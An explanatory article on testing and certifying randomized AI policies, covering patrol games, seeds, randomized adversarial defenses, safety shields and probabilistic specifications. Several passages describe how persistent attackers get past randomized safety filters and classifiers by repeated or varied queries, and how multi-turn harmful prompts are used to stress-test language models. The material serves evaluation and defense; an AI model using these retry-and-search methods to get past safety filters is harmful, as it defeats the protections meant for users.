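# Testing and certifying AI policies that act at random

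## Why random behavior is useful and hard to test

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses an action from what it observes. A fixed policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a randomized policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions and draws one, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Designers use randomized policies mostly where an opponent can study the system and exploit a pattern. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (2022) lists these security applications: police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, federal air marshal scheduling, Coast Guard patrols and wildlife protection.

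Randomness makes a system harder for an opponent to predict, and also harder to test. An ordinary software test is useful because a program that handles a case correctly once should do so again. A randomized policy can pass a test and later fail the same test with no change in the software. Customers and regulators need grounds for relying on the system, and a single successful test gives them very little.

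### A guard and two doors

A guard protects a building with two doors, A and B, but can stand at only one each night. Every night an intruder tries one door and gets in unless the guard is there.

Suppose the guard always stands at A. Once the intruder learns this, the intruder uses B and gets in every night. Alternating nightly between A and B works only until the intruder notices the pattern, and any longer schedule also fails once the intruder works it out.

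A guard who chooses door A with probability p, independently each night, stops an attempt at A with probability p and an attempt at B with probability 1 − p. An intruder who knows p picks the less guarded door, so the guard stops a share of attempts equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. That share is zero at p = 1, 30% at p = 0.7, and at its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5. An intruder who watches for a year can then learn that the odds are even, but still can't predict the guard's choice on a given night better than chance.

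A guard who picks one of two doors at random can stop an intruder half the time, but only if the intruder doesn't know which door the guard picked. The intruder may know the odds, but one who sees the guard at one door can use the other. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) models an attacker who watches the defender's moves and knows the defender's strategy but cannot predict the random choices. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the attacker sees the defender's actual choice before moving, randomizing cannot do better than the best fixed choice.

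The same paper contains an example similar to the two doors, with two routes to two targets and one perfect sensor. In this version, the attacker may also use both routes at once. An undetected attack gains the attacker 3 and loses the defender 1, while a detected attack loses the attacker 1 and gains the defender 1. Lin and colleagues prove that no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the sensor is on the first route, the attacker takes the second. The defender would then rather move the sensor to the second route, which sends the attacker back to the first. Their payoffs imply that the best fixed placement leaves the defender with −1 against an attacker who knows it, while choosing between the two placements with equal probability gives the defender 0 on average.

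*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that randomizes security schedules. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to place road checkpoints and in November 2007 to assign dog patrols to terminals. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and attackers could observe a regular schedule and plan around it. ARMOR therefore draws its schedules from a probability distribution, which game theorists call a mixed strategy (a fixed choice is a pure strategy). The probabilities are uneven because places where an attack could kill people need more protection than places where it would only damage property. Pita and colleagues claim that the program makes the best use of a given number of units, provided that the model values the targets correctly. A single day's schedule cannot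 confirm or refute this claim, because the claim is about the probabilities used to draw the schedules.

Programs are useful for randomizing behavior because people are bad at it. According to ASIS International's *software randomizes airport patrols* (2008), an article in the security trade press, people who try to vary their routine by hand invariably fall into patterns.

### Runs, seeds and states

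A run is one complete execution of the system, from start to recorded outcome. In the guard example, a run is one night. The guard picks a door at random, the intruder tries one, and a log records whether the attempt failed. The tester has to decide in advance how long a run is. If a requirement concerns ten nights of scheduling, a run is ten nights long.

The guard's coin is usually a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that produces numbers that behave like random draws, although a fixed calculation determines each one. The number that starts the generator, called the seed, determines all the later draws. Suppose the generator gives numbers between 0 and 1, and the guard takes door A when the number is below 0.5 and door B otherwise. If a certain seed produces 0.31, 0.82 and 0.07, the guard goes to A, then B, then A, and restarting the generator with that seed repeats the sequence. This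 repeatability helps a tester, but it would help an intruder just as much, because an intruder who has the seed and the algorithm could predict which door the guard will take each time.

The support of a randomized policy is the set of behaviors it produces with nonzero probability. For the guard, it contains "stand at A" and "stand at B". A behavior belongs to the support no matter how unlikely it is. If a guard deserts the post on one night in 10,000, desertion is in the support, but a tester who watches for 100 nights has a 99% chance of missing it.

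So far, each night has been independent of the last. In real systems, one step usually affects the next. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. Here, the state is the door where the guard last stood, and the actions are "stay" and "cross". Crossing requires a corridor that is blocked on one attempt in twenty, so a guard at A who chooses to cross reaches B with probability 0.95 and remains at A with probability 0.05.

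With this change, if the policy gives "stay" and "cross" equal probability, a guard who stood at A last night reaches B tonight with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. An intruder who saw the guard at A tries B, and the guard now stops 47.5% of attempts instead of 50%. To restore the even split, the policy must choose "cross" with probability 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.526. The probabilities that a designer writes into a policy can therefore differ from the frequencies that an opponent meets, and a tester has to establish which of the two a test measures.

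The last term, confidence level, concerns what a tester can conclude from a sample. Suppose a tester watches on 100 independent nights and finds the guard at A on 50 of them. A standard calculation gives a range of about 0.40 to 0.60 for the true probability, at a confidence level of 95%. This means that if the tester repeated the whole procedure many times, the calculated ranges would contain the true value at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular range has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The result also applies only to the conditions under which the tester watched.

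### What a repeatable test provides

An ordinary test relies on the same input always giving the same result. If it does, one pass shows what the program will do with that input every time, as long as nobody changes the program or its surroundings, and the remaining uncertainty is about inputs that nobody has tried. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) begins by contrasting such programs with AI agents, systems in which a language model plans, uses software tools and acts on the results. For these agents, the paper says, correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". The agents vary between runs for many reasons, but the same point applies equally to the guard.

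A policy that acts at random can pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. Suppose one guard lets the intruder in on half of all nights and another on one night in a hundred. The first guard passes a one-night test with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.99, so a single pass favors the better guard by a factor of only about two. Large test suites have the opposite problem, because an acceptable system often fails at least one test. If it passes each of 50 independent tests with probability 0.99, it passes all 50 only about 61% of the time. Rerunning failed tests makes it easier for bad systems to pass. A tester who allows up to three attempts and accepts any pass will approve the guard who fails half the time in 87.5% of cases.

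Failures also become hard to reproduce. Suppose the guard's scheduling software crashes when it draws door A ten nights in a row, which happens in one out of 1,024 ten-night runs. A developer trying to reproduce the crash with fresh draws will need 1,024 runs on average. Checking a repair is also hard, because even if the repair did nothing, 1,000 runs would finish without a crash about 38% of the time. Huo and colleagues point out that developers may also be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, an accident of sampling or something in the environment. A recorded seed can reproduce the crash at once, but only if the tester can also restore the other conditions of the run.

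Randomness also makes it harder to compare versions. When a fixed program gives a new answer to an old input, something has changed. But two copies of the same randomized guard, started from different seeds, have only a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the same doors on five successive nights, so a difference in their records doesn't show whether the software differs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing AI agents, replaces the old criterion with one about probabilities: the new version is worse if its chance of passing has fallen by more than a stated margin. This is the right criterion, but a tester can't apply it by comparing two outputs. Suppose the old guard stopped 50 attempts in 100 and the new one stopped 42. Two identical guards would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time.

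### Deliberate and incidental randomness

Programmers have long tried to eliminate flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change in the code. Bhardwaj cites research finding that flaky results make up 2–16% of test failures in large software projects, and argues that for AI agents the variation is a feature that tests must accommodate. This claim is too general, because designers intend only some of the variation in a system, and testers should treat intended and unintended variation differently.

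Deliberate randomness is part of a system's design. Someone chose its probabilities, and the system does its job worse without it. Incidental variation comes from timing, hardware, changing data or other circumstances, and nobody chose its distribution. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the system would lose if every draw were fixed and known in advance. The guard would be useless, while a program that processes refunds would usually lose nothing its owner cares about.

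Whether a language model's random sampling counts as deliberate, in the sense that matters here, depends on the task. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the random draws a model uses to pick each successive piece of text from variation that comes from elsewhere, such as servers, retrieved documents, software tools and live databases. The draws are an explicit mechanism in the software, but that alone doesn't make them deliberate, because the same model can often run without them by always taking the most probable piece of text, at some risk of repetitive output. Sampling may serve a purpose in a negotiation with a watchful opponent, but in the refund program it is probably a default setting that nobody reconsidered.

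Hydari and Iqbal also note that whether an output counts as random depends on what the tester holds fixed. Until someone sets the random number generator, a model's output is a sample from a distribution. If the tester fixes the generator's state, the model, its input, the selection method and the numerical conditions, the output is a deterministic function of them. Both descriptions apply to the same system, and a tester needs the distribution to judge how it will behave in use and the deterministic function to examine a single run.

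Incidental variation can hide faults in deliberate randomization, so it helps to remove the incidental variation before measuring. Suppose a defect restarts the guard's random number generator from the same seed every evening. The first number is always 0.31, so the guard always sets out for door A. If a blocked corridor or a late shift occasionally leaves the guard at door B, the log shows both doors. A careless reader may conclude that the randomization works, even though an intruder who tries door B would get in on nearly every night.

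### Why narrow systems need an answer

A narrow AI system performs a limited task, such as translating text or scheduling patrols. One of the main arguments for trusting such systems is that people can test them. Drexler (2019) develops this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposes that advanced AI could consist of many task-focused services instead of a single general agent that modifies itself. He argues that stable products built for specific purposes are well suited to extensive testing before deployment, and that developers can test components separately and reuse the ones that have proved reliable. He adds that developers try to make systems behave predictably, which contributes to safety even when they only partly succeed.

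The two-door guard has only one task and two actions, about as narrow as a system can be, yet it still cannot pass a repeatable test. Its narrowness still helps, because a tester can list every action in the support, which is infeasible for a system that writes free text. But "predictable" has to take on a different meaning. The certifier should be able to predict, within stated limits, how often the guard will stand at each door and how often an intruder will get in, but nobody should be able to predict which door the guard will choose next. Reuse also requires more care, since the frequencies measured in one building may not hold in another with a worse corridor.

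Drexler's argument therefore applies to randomized systems only if some other kind of evidence can replace repeatable tests. That evidence must support a claim about thousands of future runs from a limited number of past ones, let a developer reproduce a failure after it has happened, and distinguish a worse version of the policy from one that was unlucky in testing. It must also remain valid when the opponent has studied the policy for longer than the tester has.

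## Deciding where to randomize and keeping the choice within safe actions

Randomness makes a policy harder to test, so a designer should use it only where every fixed policy would do worse. The clearest case is a contest like the one between the guard and the intruder, where any fixed choice fails once the opponent knows it. Mixing actions can also help without an opponent, when the system must respect several limits and each fixed policy breaks one of them.

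Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast road, which takes 10 minutes and damages the package on 4% of trips, or a slow road, which takes 30 minutes and never damages anything. The operator wants an average time of at most 26 minutes and damage on at most 1% of trips. Always taking the fast road breaks the damage limit, and always taking the slow road breaks the time limit. If the robot takes the fast road with probability q, it averages 30 − 20q minutes and damages the package on 4q% of trips, so it meets both limits when q is between 0.20 and 0.25.

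A fixed rotation might work as well as choosing at random. A robot that takes the fast road on every fifth trip also averages 26 minutes, with damage on 0.8% of trips, and a tester can check the schedule by reading it. The robot needs randomness only if the limits apply to each trip separately, perhaps because every customer should face the same risk, or if a thief could profit from knowing which trips use the fast road.

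### Attackers who repeat themselves

Designers of machine-learning systems have also used randomness to make attacks harder to compute. Much of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which label images. An attacker can often cause a wrong label by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Many defenses add random noise to the image, or transform it at random, before the classifier labels it. This makes the classifier a randomized policy, with the image as the observation and the label as the action.

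In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued against randomizing a classifier's defenses. They considered an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier labels the image correctly with probability p on each try, independently, it labels all N tries correctly with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, that is only 37% for 100 tries. A classifier that always adds the same noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker.

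They showed this effect in randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The random version lost accuracy as the number of tries rose, even with the 100 copies per vote that its designers had used, while a version with fixed noise kept the same accuracy. The fixed version's advantage is an average over images. On a particular image, its noise may happen to produce a wrong answer, which the classifier will then repeat every time.

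Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who improves the image step by step. They made deterministic versions of three published defenses by resetting the seed before each prediction, then attacked both these and the originals. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each prediction was a vote over about five noisy copies of the image. The two versions also performed almost identically for a defense that adds noise and then adjusts the image with an energy-based model, which scores how realistic an image looks.

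The results for DiffPure, the last of the three, were less clear. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Under attack, the random original labeled 88% of images correctly, compared with 67% for a copy with one fixed noise pattern and 83% for a copy that alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection came from the noise removal. But fixing the noise lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, which partly contradicts their claim that randomness is unnecessary. Alternating between two patterns recovered 16 of those points without any fresh randomness, so some of the benefit may come from variety alone.

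### Weak randomness and hidden randomness

A year earlier, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that many random defenses barely slowed attackers. Evaluators usually attack such defenses by averaging over several random draws before each change to the image. Gao and colleagues repeated published attacks on five defenses without the averaging, using more or smaller steps where necessary, and still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. They explain that an attack with many small steps already averages out a modest amount of randomness.

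Stronger randomness has a different problem. A classifier is useful only if it can see past the noise, but the better it does so, the less the noise protects it. Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple classifier that receives one number and guesses its class from the sign. The numbers in one class have mean +1 and those in the other have mean −1, both with variance 1. The defense adds random noise with mean 1, and the attacker can shift the number by a limited amount. For noise of variance 1 and a shift of 0.5, their formulas give these results:

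| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over very many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of initially correct answers that survive an attack, and on this measure noise helps until adjustment and voting cancel it. In the last column, however, both noisy classifiers give fewer correct answers under attack than the undefended one. They seem robust partly because they got many of the vulnerable cases wrong before the attack. A tester should therefore ask for accuracy under attack as a share of all cases.

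In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later disagreed with Lucas and colleagues about the source of DiffPure's protection. Defenses of this type lost most of their robustness when the attacker had both the model and the exact noise values the model would use. A version that draws noise in two stages kept a significant part of its robustness when the attacker knew only the first-stage draws.

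Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, compare the published figures for DiffPure. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack, later evaluators found 46.84% with a stronger attack, and the figure fell to 16.8% with the randomness removed. These results suggest that DiffPure's robustness came more from hidden noise, and less from denoising, than Lucas and colleagues believed. The 67% they reported for the fixed-noise copy probably reflects a weaker attack, although the test conditions also differed. Liu and Wei divide measured robustness into a part that remains when the noise is fixed and a part that exists only because randomness misdirects the attack. Anyone who learns the seed can remove the second part.

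The same research supports the other claim in the 2023 argument, that randomness hinders evaluators. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) covers defenses that randomly mask or replace parts of a language model's input. Their measured robustness stayed above 60% under a strong attack, but according to the paper, the true figure is expected to be quite low. The attack probably missed many inputs that would have worked. The paper recommends supplementing such attacks with mathematically proven lower bounds on robustness.

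Three defenses from 2026 handle the repetition problem differently. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses a fixed pattern, because an attacker could expose a random version by repeating one input until two different outputs appeared. *ADS-C* (2026), a defense against copying a model through its answers, also makes the output depend only on the input, but the same few inputs therefore always get wrong answers. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) keeps the randomness. It scales the classifier's scores by a random amount, and widening the range of amounts forces an attacker who averages the outputs to send more queries. It still cut an averaging attacker's success rate by at least about 45%, whereas such an attacker succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older random defense.

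### The price of a failed try

Suppose a filter blocks any harmful request with probability 0.9, independently each time. An attacker who keeps sending the same request needs 10 tries on average to get through, and the probability of getting through within 22 tries is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%.

Now suppose a fixed filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and always the same ones. Repeating a blocked request is useless, but an attacker can vary it. If each variation has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the attacker finds one that works within 22 tries 90% of the time, as with the random filter. That request then works every time. To get through 100 times, the attacker needs about 109 tries against the fixed filter and about 1,000 against the random one.

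The choice between the two filters depends on how much a failed try hurts the attacker and whether the attacker can search for gaps. The intruder at the two doors loses a lot by failing, because an arrest ends the attempts. Suppose an attacker gains G from a success and loses L from a failure. A single try against the random filter is then worth 0.1G − 0.9L on average, which is positive only if G is more than nine times L. An attacker with a private copy of the fixed filter can find a gap without risking a failure, so randomness is worth having there. If failed tries don't hurt the attacker and the attacker has no good way to search, the fixed filter is better.

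If failed attempts carry no penalty and searching is easy, an attacker will soon get past either filter, so the designer has to change those conditions. Locking an account after three failed tries reduces the attacker's chance against the random filter to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, as long as the attacker cannot open another account. A fair comparison of two policies tests each against the opponent that damages it most. Exploitability, which a later section defines and measures, is how much worse a policy does against such an opponent than the best result that can be guaranteed.

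### Removing unsafe actions before the draw

A designer who randomizes a policy's actions can add a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while the policy is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to do this. The shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe.

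One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in each second, and up to 1 liter flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters. A rule that looked only one second ahead would allow opening the valve at 97 liters, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close.

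Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game between the controller, which tries to avoid failure forever, and the environment, which may do anything the model allows. An algorithm finds every state from which the controller can always succeed, and the shield permits an action only if it leads to such a state whatever the environment does. They prove that the shield prevents every violation and blocks an action only if it could lead to one under the model. These guarantees depend on the model, so if a fault let 3 liters per second into the tank, the 93-liter rule would no longer be safe.

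This guarantee covers every behavior a randomized policy can produce. If all the permitted actions are safe, any draw from them is safe, whatever the probabilities, so testers don't need to sample thousands of runs to establish safety. The shield is deterministic, so ordinary repeatable tests work on it. Testers still have to check that the model covers the real environment, that the software matches the computed shield, and that no action can bypass the shield.

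### When no action is perfectly safe

In many systems every action carries some risk, so a shield that permits only perfectly safe actions would block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) allow some risk in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They measure an action's risk in a given state as the lowest probability of later failure that the system can achieve after taking the action. The section on model checking explains how to compute it. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.

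Suppose the safest action carries a 2% risk. At δ = 0.5 the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 4%, at δ = 1 it permits only the safest action, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The shield always permits the safest action, so the policy can always act.

Jansen and colleagues tried their shield on a learning program that played Pac-Man. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the program won 4% of its training games without the shield and 84% with it. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the figures were 4% and 40%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the program never won with or without the shield, because a shield that looked ten steps ahead could not keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man.

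Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run, because the calculation of each action's risk assumes that the policy will choose as safely as possible afterward. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. The last step fails with probability 10% whatever the policy does. Each of the first two steps offers a harmless action and one that adds a 10% chance of immediate failure. Taking one risky action brings the total risk to 19%, which is within a limit of 20% for the whole run, but taking both brings it to 27.1%. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits both, since each one alone only raises the risk from 10% to 19%.

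Remembering earlier choices helps a shield, but Heck and colleagues prove that for limits on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 100%, there are systems in which no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the system enters one of two branches with equal probability, and each branch offers a safe action and one that always leads to failure. At most half of all runs may fail. A policy that takes the bad action on only one branch meets this limit, but one that takes it on both always fails. The shield has information only about the current branch. If it permits the bad action on both branches, it allows the policy that always fails. If it blocks the action on either branch, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

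One solution is to limit how often the policy may draw a risky action. In the same example, the shield can cap the probability of the bad action at p on one branch and at 1 − p on the other. The failure probability is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 50% for any p. The designer still has to choose p, which sets how the permitted risk is divided between the branches. A tester has to check probabilities as well as a list of actions, because a policy that draws the bad action more often than its cap breaks the guarantee.

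Heck and colleagues also build shields from logs of past behavior. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and add logged choices one at a time, keeping a choice only if the worst policy that the shield would then permit still meets the limit. In a power-management model with a failure limit of 1%, a greedy program failed 1.0% of the time under this shield. The same program failed 47.9% of the time under a common shield that limits how much risk each action may add. The new shield's guarantee assumes complete knowledge of the model's probabilities.

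That assumption is hard to meet when part of the environment is an opponent. Jansen and colleagues learned their ghosts' behavior by watching them, so the computed risks would be wrong if an opponent later changed tactics. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes shields designed for the worst possible behavior from an adversary. These shields are safer against an opponent who adapts, but they may block more actions. Uncertain sensors are another difficulty, for which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes adjusting the policy's probabilities according to how likely each action is to be safe. An action that might be unsafe may then keep a nonzero probability, so the tester cannot skip sampling, as a strict shield would allow.

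### How shields make a policy predictable

A shield can remove so many actions that it defeats the purpose of randomizing. In a small corridor model that Heck and colleagues tested, a shield that allowed no risk permitted only 2% of a greedy program's choices. The shield they built from logs permitted 20% with a 10% failure limit and 97% with a 20% limit. A version that ignored the history of the run permitted only 2% at the 10% limit. Designers can therefore leave more actions to randomize among by accepting more risk or by having the shield use more of the run's history.

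The number of permitted actions limits how unpredictable a policy can be. An opponent who knows the permitted actions can guess the next one correctly at least half the time if there are two, and every time if there is only one. Averaging unpredictability over all states can hide this problem, because an opponent may be able to cause the states with the fewest choices. Suppose a safety rule sends the guard to door A whenever the fire alarm there goes off. An intruder can set off the alarm and walk in through door B. A tester should list the states with only one or two permitted actions and find out how easily an opponent could cause them.

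How a shield replaces blocked actions also affects predictability. Suppose a guard chooses door A, door B and a loading bay with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the loading bay whenever a truck is moving there. Heck and colleagues redistribute the blocked probability in proportion to the probabilities of the remaining actions, which gives 0.5 for each door. Some shields of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues describe always substitute the same safe action. If that action is door A, its probability rises to 0.6 while door B stays at 0.4, so an intruder who tries B meets the guard only 40% of the time. The tester therefore has to measure the action frequencies with the shield in place.

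A permissive policy gives a set of permitted actions for each state and leaves the final choice open, which makes these questions easier to separate. A certifier can first check that every action in the set is acceptable, then examine the probabilities with which the system chooses among them. Control improvisation, which the next section describes, requires a system both to obey hard limits and to remain sufficiently random.

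## Writing requirements for a distribution of behavior

A requirement for a fixed program usually describes what the program must do in a given situation. For a randomized policy, many of the important requirements describe how often it must do something. "Stand at door A on half of all nights" is a distribution-level specification, meaning a requirement on the probabilities of behaviors, which no single run can satisfy or break. A specification for a randomized policy may combine several kinds of requirement:

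| Requirement | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for every run | Pr(run obeys the rule) = 1 | The agent never deletes a file before backing it up. |
| Ceiling on bad runs | Pr(bad run) ≤ ε | The robot damages the package on at most 1% of trips. |
| Floor and ceiling on a behavior | λ ≤ Pr(behavior) ≤ ρ | The agent calls the checking tool in over 95% of runs. |
| Minimum entropy | −Σ p log₂ p ≥ h | The guard's choice of door has an entropy of at least 0.99 bits. |
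| Comparison between runs | Pr(behavior) differs by at most d between two situations | The guard's chance of standing at A is the same, to within one percentage point, whether the safe is full or empty. |

Here Pr is the probability over runs, p is the probability of each possible behavior in turn, and the other letters are limits that the customer chooses.

The rule about backups is the only requirement in the table that a single run can break, but its wording leaves gaps. The verdict rule, which labels each run as pass or fail, has to specify whether a backup that stopped halfway counts. An agent that does nothing also obeys the rule about backups, so the customer needs a second requirement, that the agent finish its tasks. Rules about the order of events can be written in temporal logic, a formal notation that the section on model checking explains.

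The requirement about the checking tool has a different problem: an agent can meet it while leaving too many risky runs unchecked. Suppose 40% of runs only answer a question and 60% change files. An agent that calls the tool in every question run and in 92% of the file-changing runs calls it in 95.2% of runs overall. This passes the 95% threshold, but 8% of the risky runs go unchecked. If the checks matter only when files change, the requirement should be Pr(tool call, given that the run changes files) > 0.95.

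Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is on average. An even choice between two doors has an entropy of 1 bit, and a floor of 0.99 bits keeps the probability of each door between about 0.44 and 0.56. With more behaviors, two distributions can have the same entropy even though one is much easier to guess. An even choice among 64 patrol routes has 6 bits of entropy, and so does the choice of a guard who takes a favorite route half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 1,024 others. An intruder who bets on the favorite is right half the time, compared with one time in 64 for the even choice. A customer who worries about a single good guess should therefore also set a ceiling on the probability of the most likely behavior.

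Requirements that compare runs with one another are called probabilistic hyperproperties. Suppose the safe is full on half of all nights, and the guard stands at A on 70% of full nights and 30% of empty ones. Over the year the guard is at each door half the time, which satisfies every frequency and entropy limit in the table. But anyone who sees the guard at A can infer that the safe is probably full. Only comparing full nights with empty ones reveals the problem. Other requirements limit how a distribution over states changes from one step to the next. The section on model checking covers both kinds.

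### The averaging trap

A failure probability usually averages over inputs as well as random draws, so it can hide whether failures are concentrated on particular inputs. Suppose two agents handle refund requests of 10,000 equally common kinds, and each fails on 1% of requests. One could fail on 1% of its attempts at every kind of request, while the other fails every time on 100 kinds and never on the remaining 9,900.

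The agents behave very differently in use. If a customer retries a failed request, the erratic agent will fail three times in a row once in a million cases, while the blinkered agent will keep failing. If the 100 difficult kinds of request grow from 1% to 5% of all requests, the blinkered agent's failure rate rises to 5% and the erratic agent's doesn't change. An opponent who chooses the requests can make the blinkered agent fail every time, just as an attacker who finds a gap in a fixed filter can keep using it.

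The two cases can be separated using f(x), the failure probability on input x. A ceiling on the average requires the mean of f(x) over the expected inputs to be at most ε, and both agents meet it at ε = 1%. A ceiling on every input requires f(x) ≤ ε for all x. The erratic agent meets this at ε = 1%, but the blinkered agent doesn't meet it for any ε below 100%. A compromise is to allow f(x) to exceed ε on at most a small share of inputs.

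The erratic agent could be certified for a failure rate of at most 1%, whatever the mix of requests. The blinkered agent needs a certificate that either names the expected mix or excludes the 100 kinds of request the agent can't handle.

A tester cannot distinguish the agents with the common design of drawing requests at random and running each one once. Every run has a 1% chance of failing with either agent, so the results follow the same distribution however many runs the tester makes. The tester can distinguish them by running each request more than once. With 1,000 random requests and two runs of each, the tester should expect the blinkered agent to fail twice on about 10 requests, and the erratic agent to fail twice on only 0.1.

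### Specifying a distribution of prompts

An average has no definite meaning until someone states what it is an average over. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying this for systems built on language models. One example requires a model's response to be safe with probability at least 0.99 over a specified distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. A Lumos program contains the procedure for drawing the prompts, the verdict rule, the number of runs and the confidence level.

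One program tests whether a model stays safe through a conversation of three questions. It uses a graph in which each node is a harmful question and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, then one of its neighbors, then an unused neighbor of the second question. It asks the model the three questions in order, including the conversation so far each time. An external judge labels every response, and the run passes only if all three are safe. The program repeats this a chosen number of times and calculates a range for the probability of a safe conversation.

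A specification can give some conversations more weight than others, and the weights affect whether a model passes. Suppose a model stays safe in 99.9% of conversations about one topic and 90% of those about another. If 95% of the conversations concern the easier topic, the model is safe 99.4% of the time and meets a floor of 0.99. With an even split, it is safe only 95% of the time and fails. A certificate that gives the probability without the weights is therefore incomplete.

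The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the external tools keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. For example, a language model used as the judge needs a fresh session for every run.

Narrow distributions of prompts can expose weaknesses that a broad average would dilute. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. A Lumos specification can still hide weaknesses in an average, because a single pass or fail per prompt doesn't show whether failures are spread evenly. To test whether a model reveals private email information, the researchers added a verifier that covers the model's whole distribution of answers to one prompt at a time. They concluded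 with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing the information under their adversarial prompts.

Research on agent safety seldom uses probabilities in this way. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Thirteen were based on temporal logic, and only one, a monitor that forecasts violations, was based on a probabilistic model. The survey classifies studies by their mathematical basis, so it could miss a study that states a target failure rate without using a probabilistic model. When the reviewers repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten earlier studies they had missed. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but Dantas and colleagues reasonably call the scarcity a gap, given that these agents behave randomly.

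Translating a requirement into formal notation can also change its meaning. The survey cites a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Someone who knows what the customer wanted should check the formal version before anyone tests against it.

### Requiring both safety and randomness

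The requirements so far limit a policy's behavior, and a deterministic policy might satisfy most of them. Control improvisation requires both randomness and safety. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) traces the idea to programs that improvise jazz. Such a program should follow the harmony, stay recognizably close to a given melody and avoid playing the same variation every time. Similarly, a patrol robot must not hit anything and should usually take an efficient route, but an intruder should not be able to predict that route.

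Let I be the set of routes that obey the strict rules, and A the routes in I that also have the preferred quality, such as efficiency. A limit on length keeps both sets finite. If the policy takes route w with probability D(w), the three constraints are:

- **Hard constraint:** Pr(w is in I) = 1.
- **Soft constraint:** Pr(w is in A) ≥ 1 − ε.
- **Randomness constraint:** λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every route w in I.

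The ceiling ρ limits an opponent's chance of guessing the whole route in advance. The floor λ can be zero for a patrol, but a positive floor is useful when the policy generates software tests and every possible test should have some chance of appearing.

Fremont and colleagues prove that a designer can find out whether a solution exists by counting the routes. Writing |I| and |A| for the sizes of the two sets, a solution exists exactly when all of these hold:

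- 1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ
- |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ
- |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

Each preferred route can have probability at most ρ, so together they can have at most ρ|A|. The soft constraint requires their total probability to be at least 1 − ε, which gives the condition on |A|. The other conditions follow from similar sums. When λ is zero, the limits that involve it disappear.

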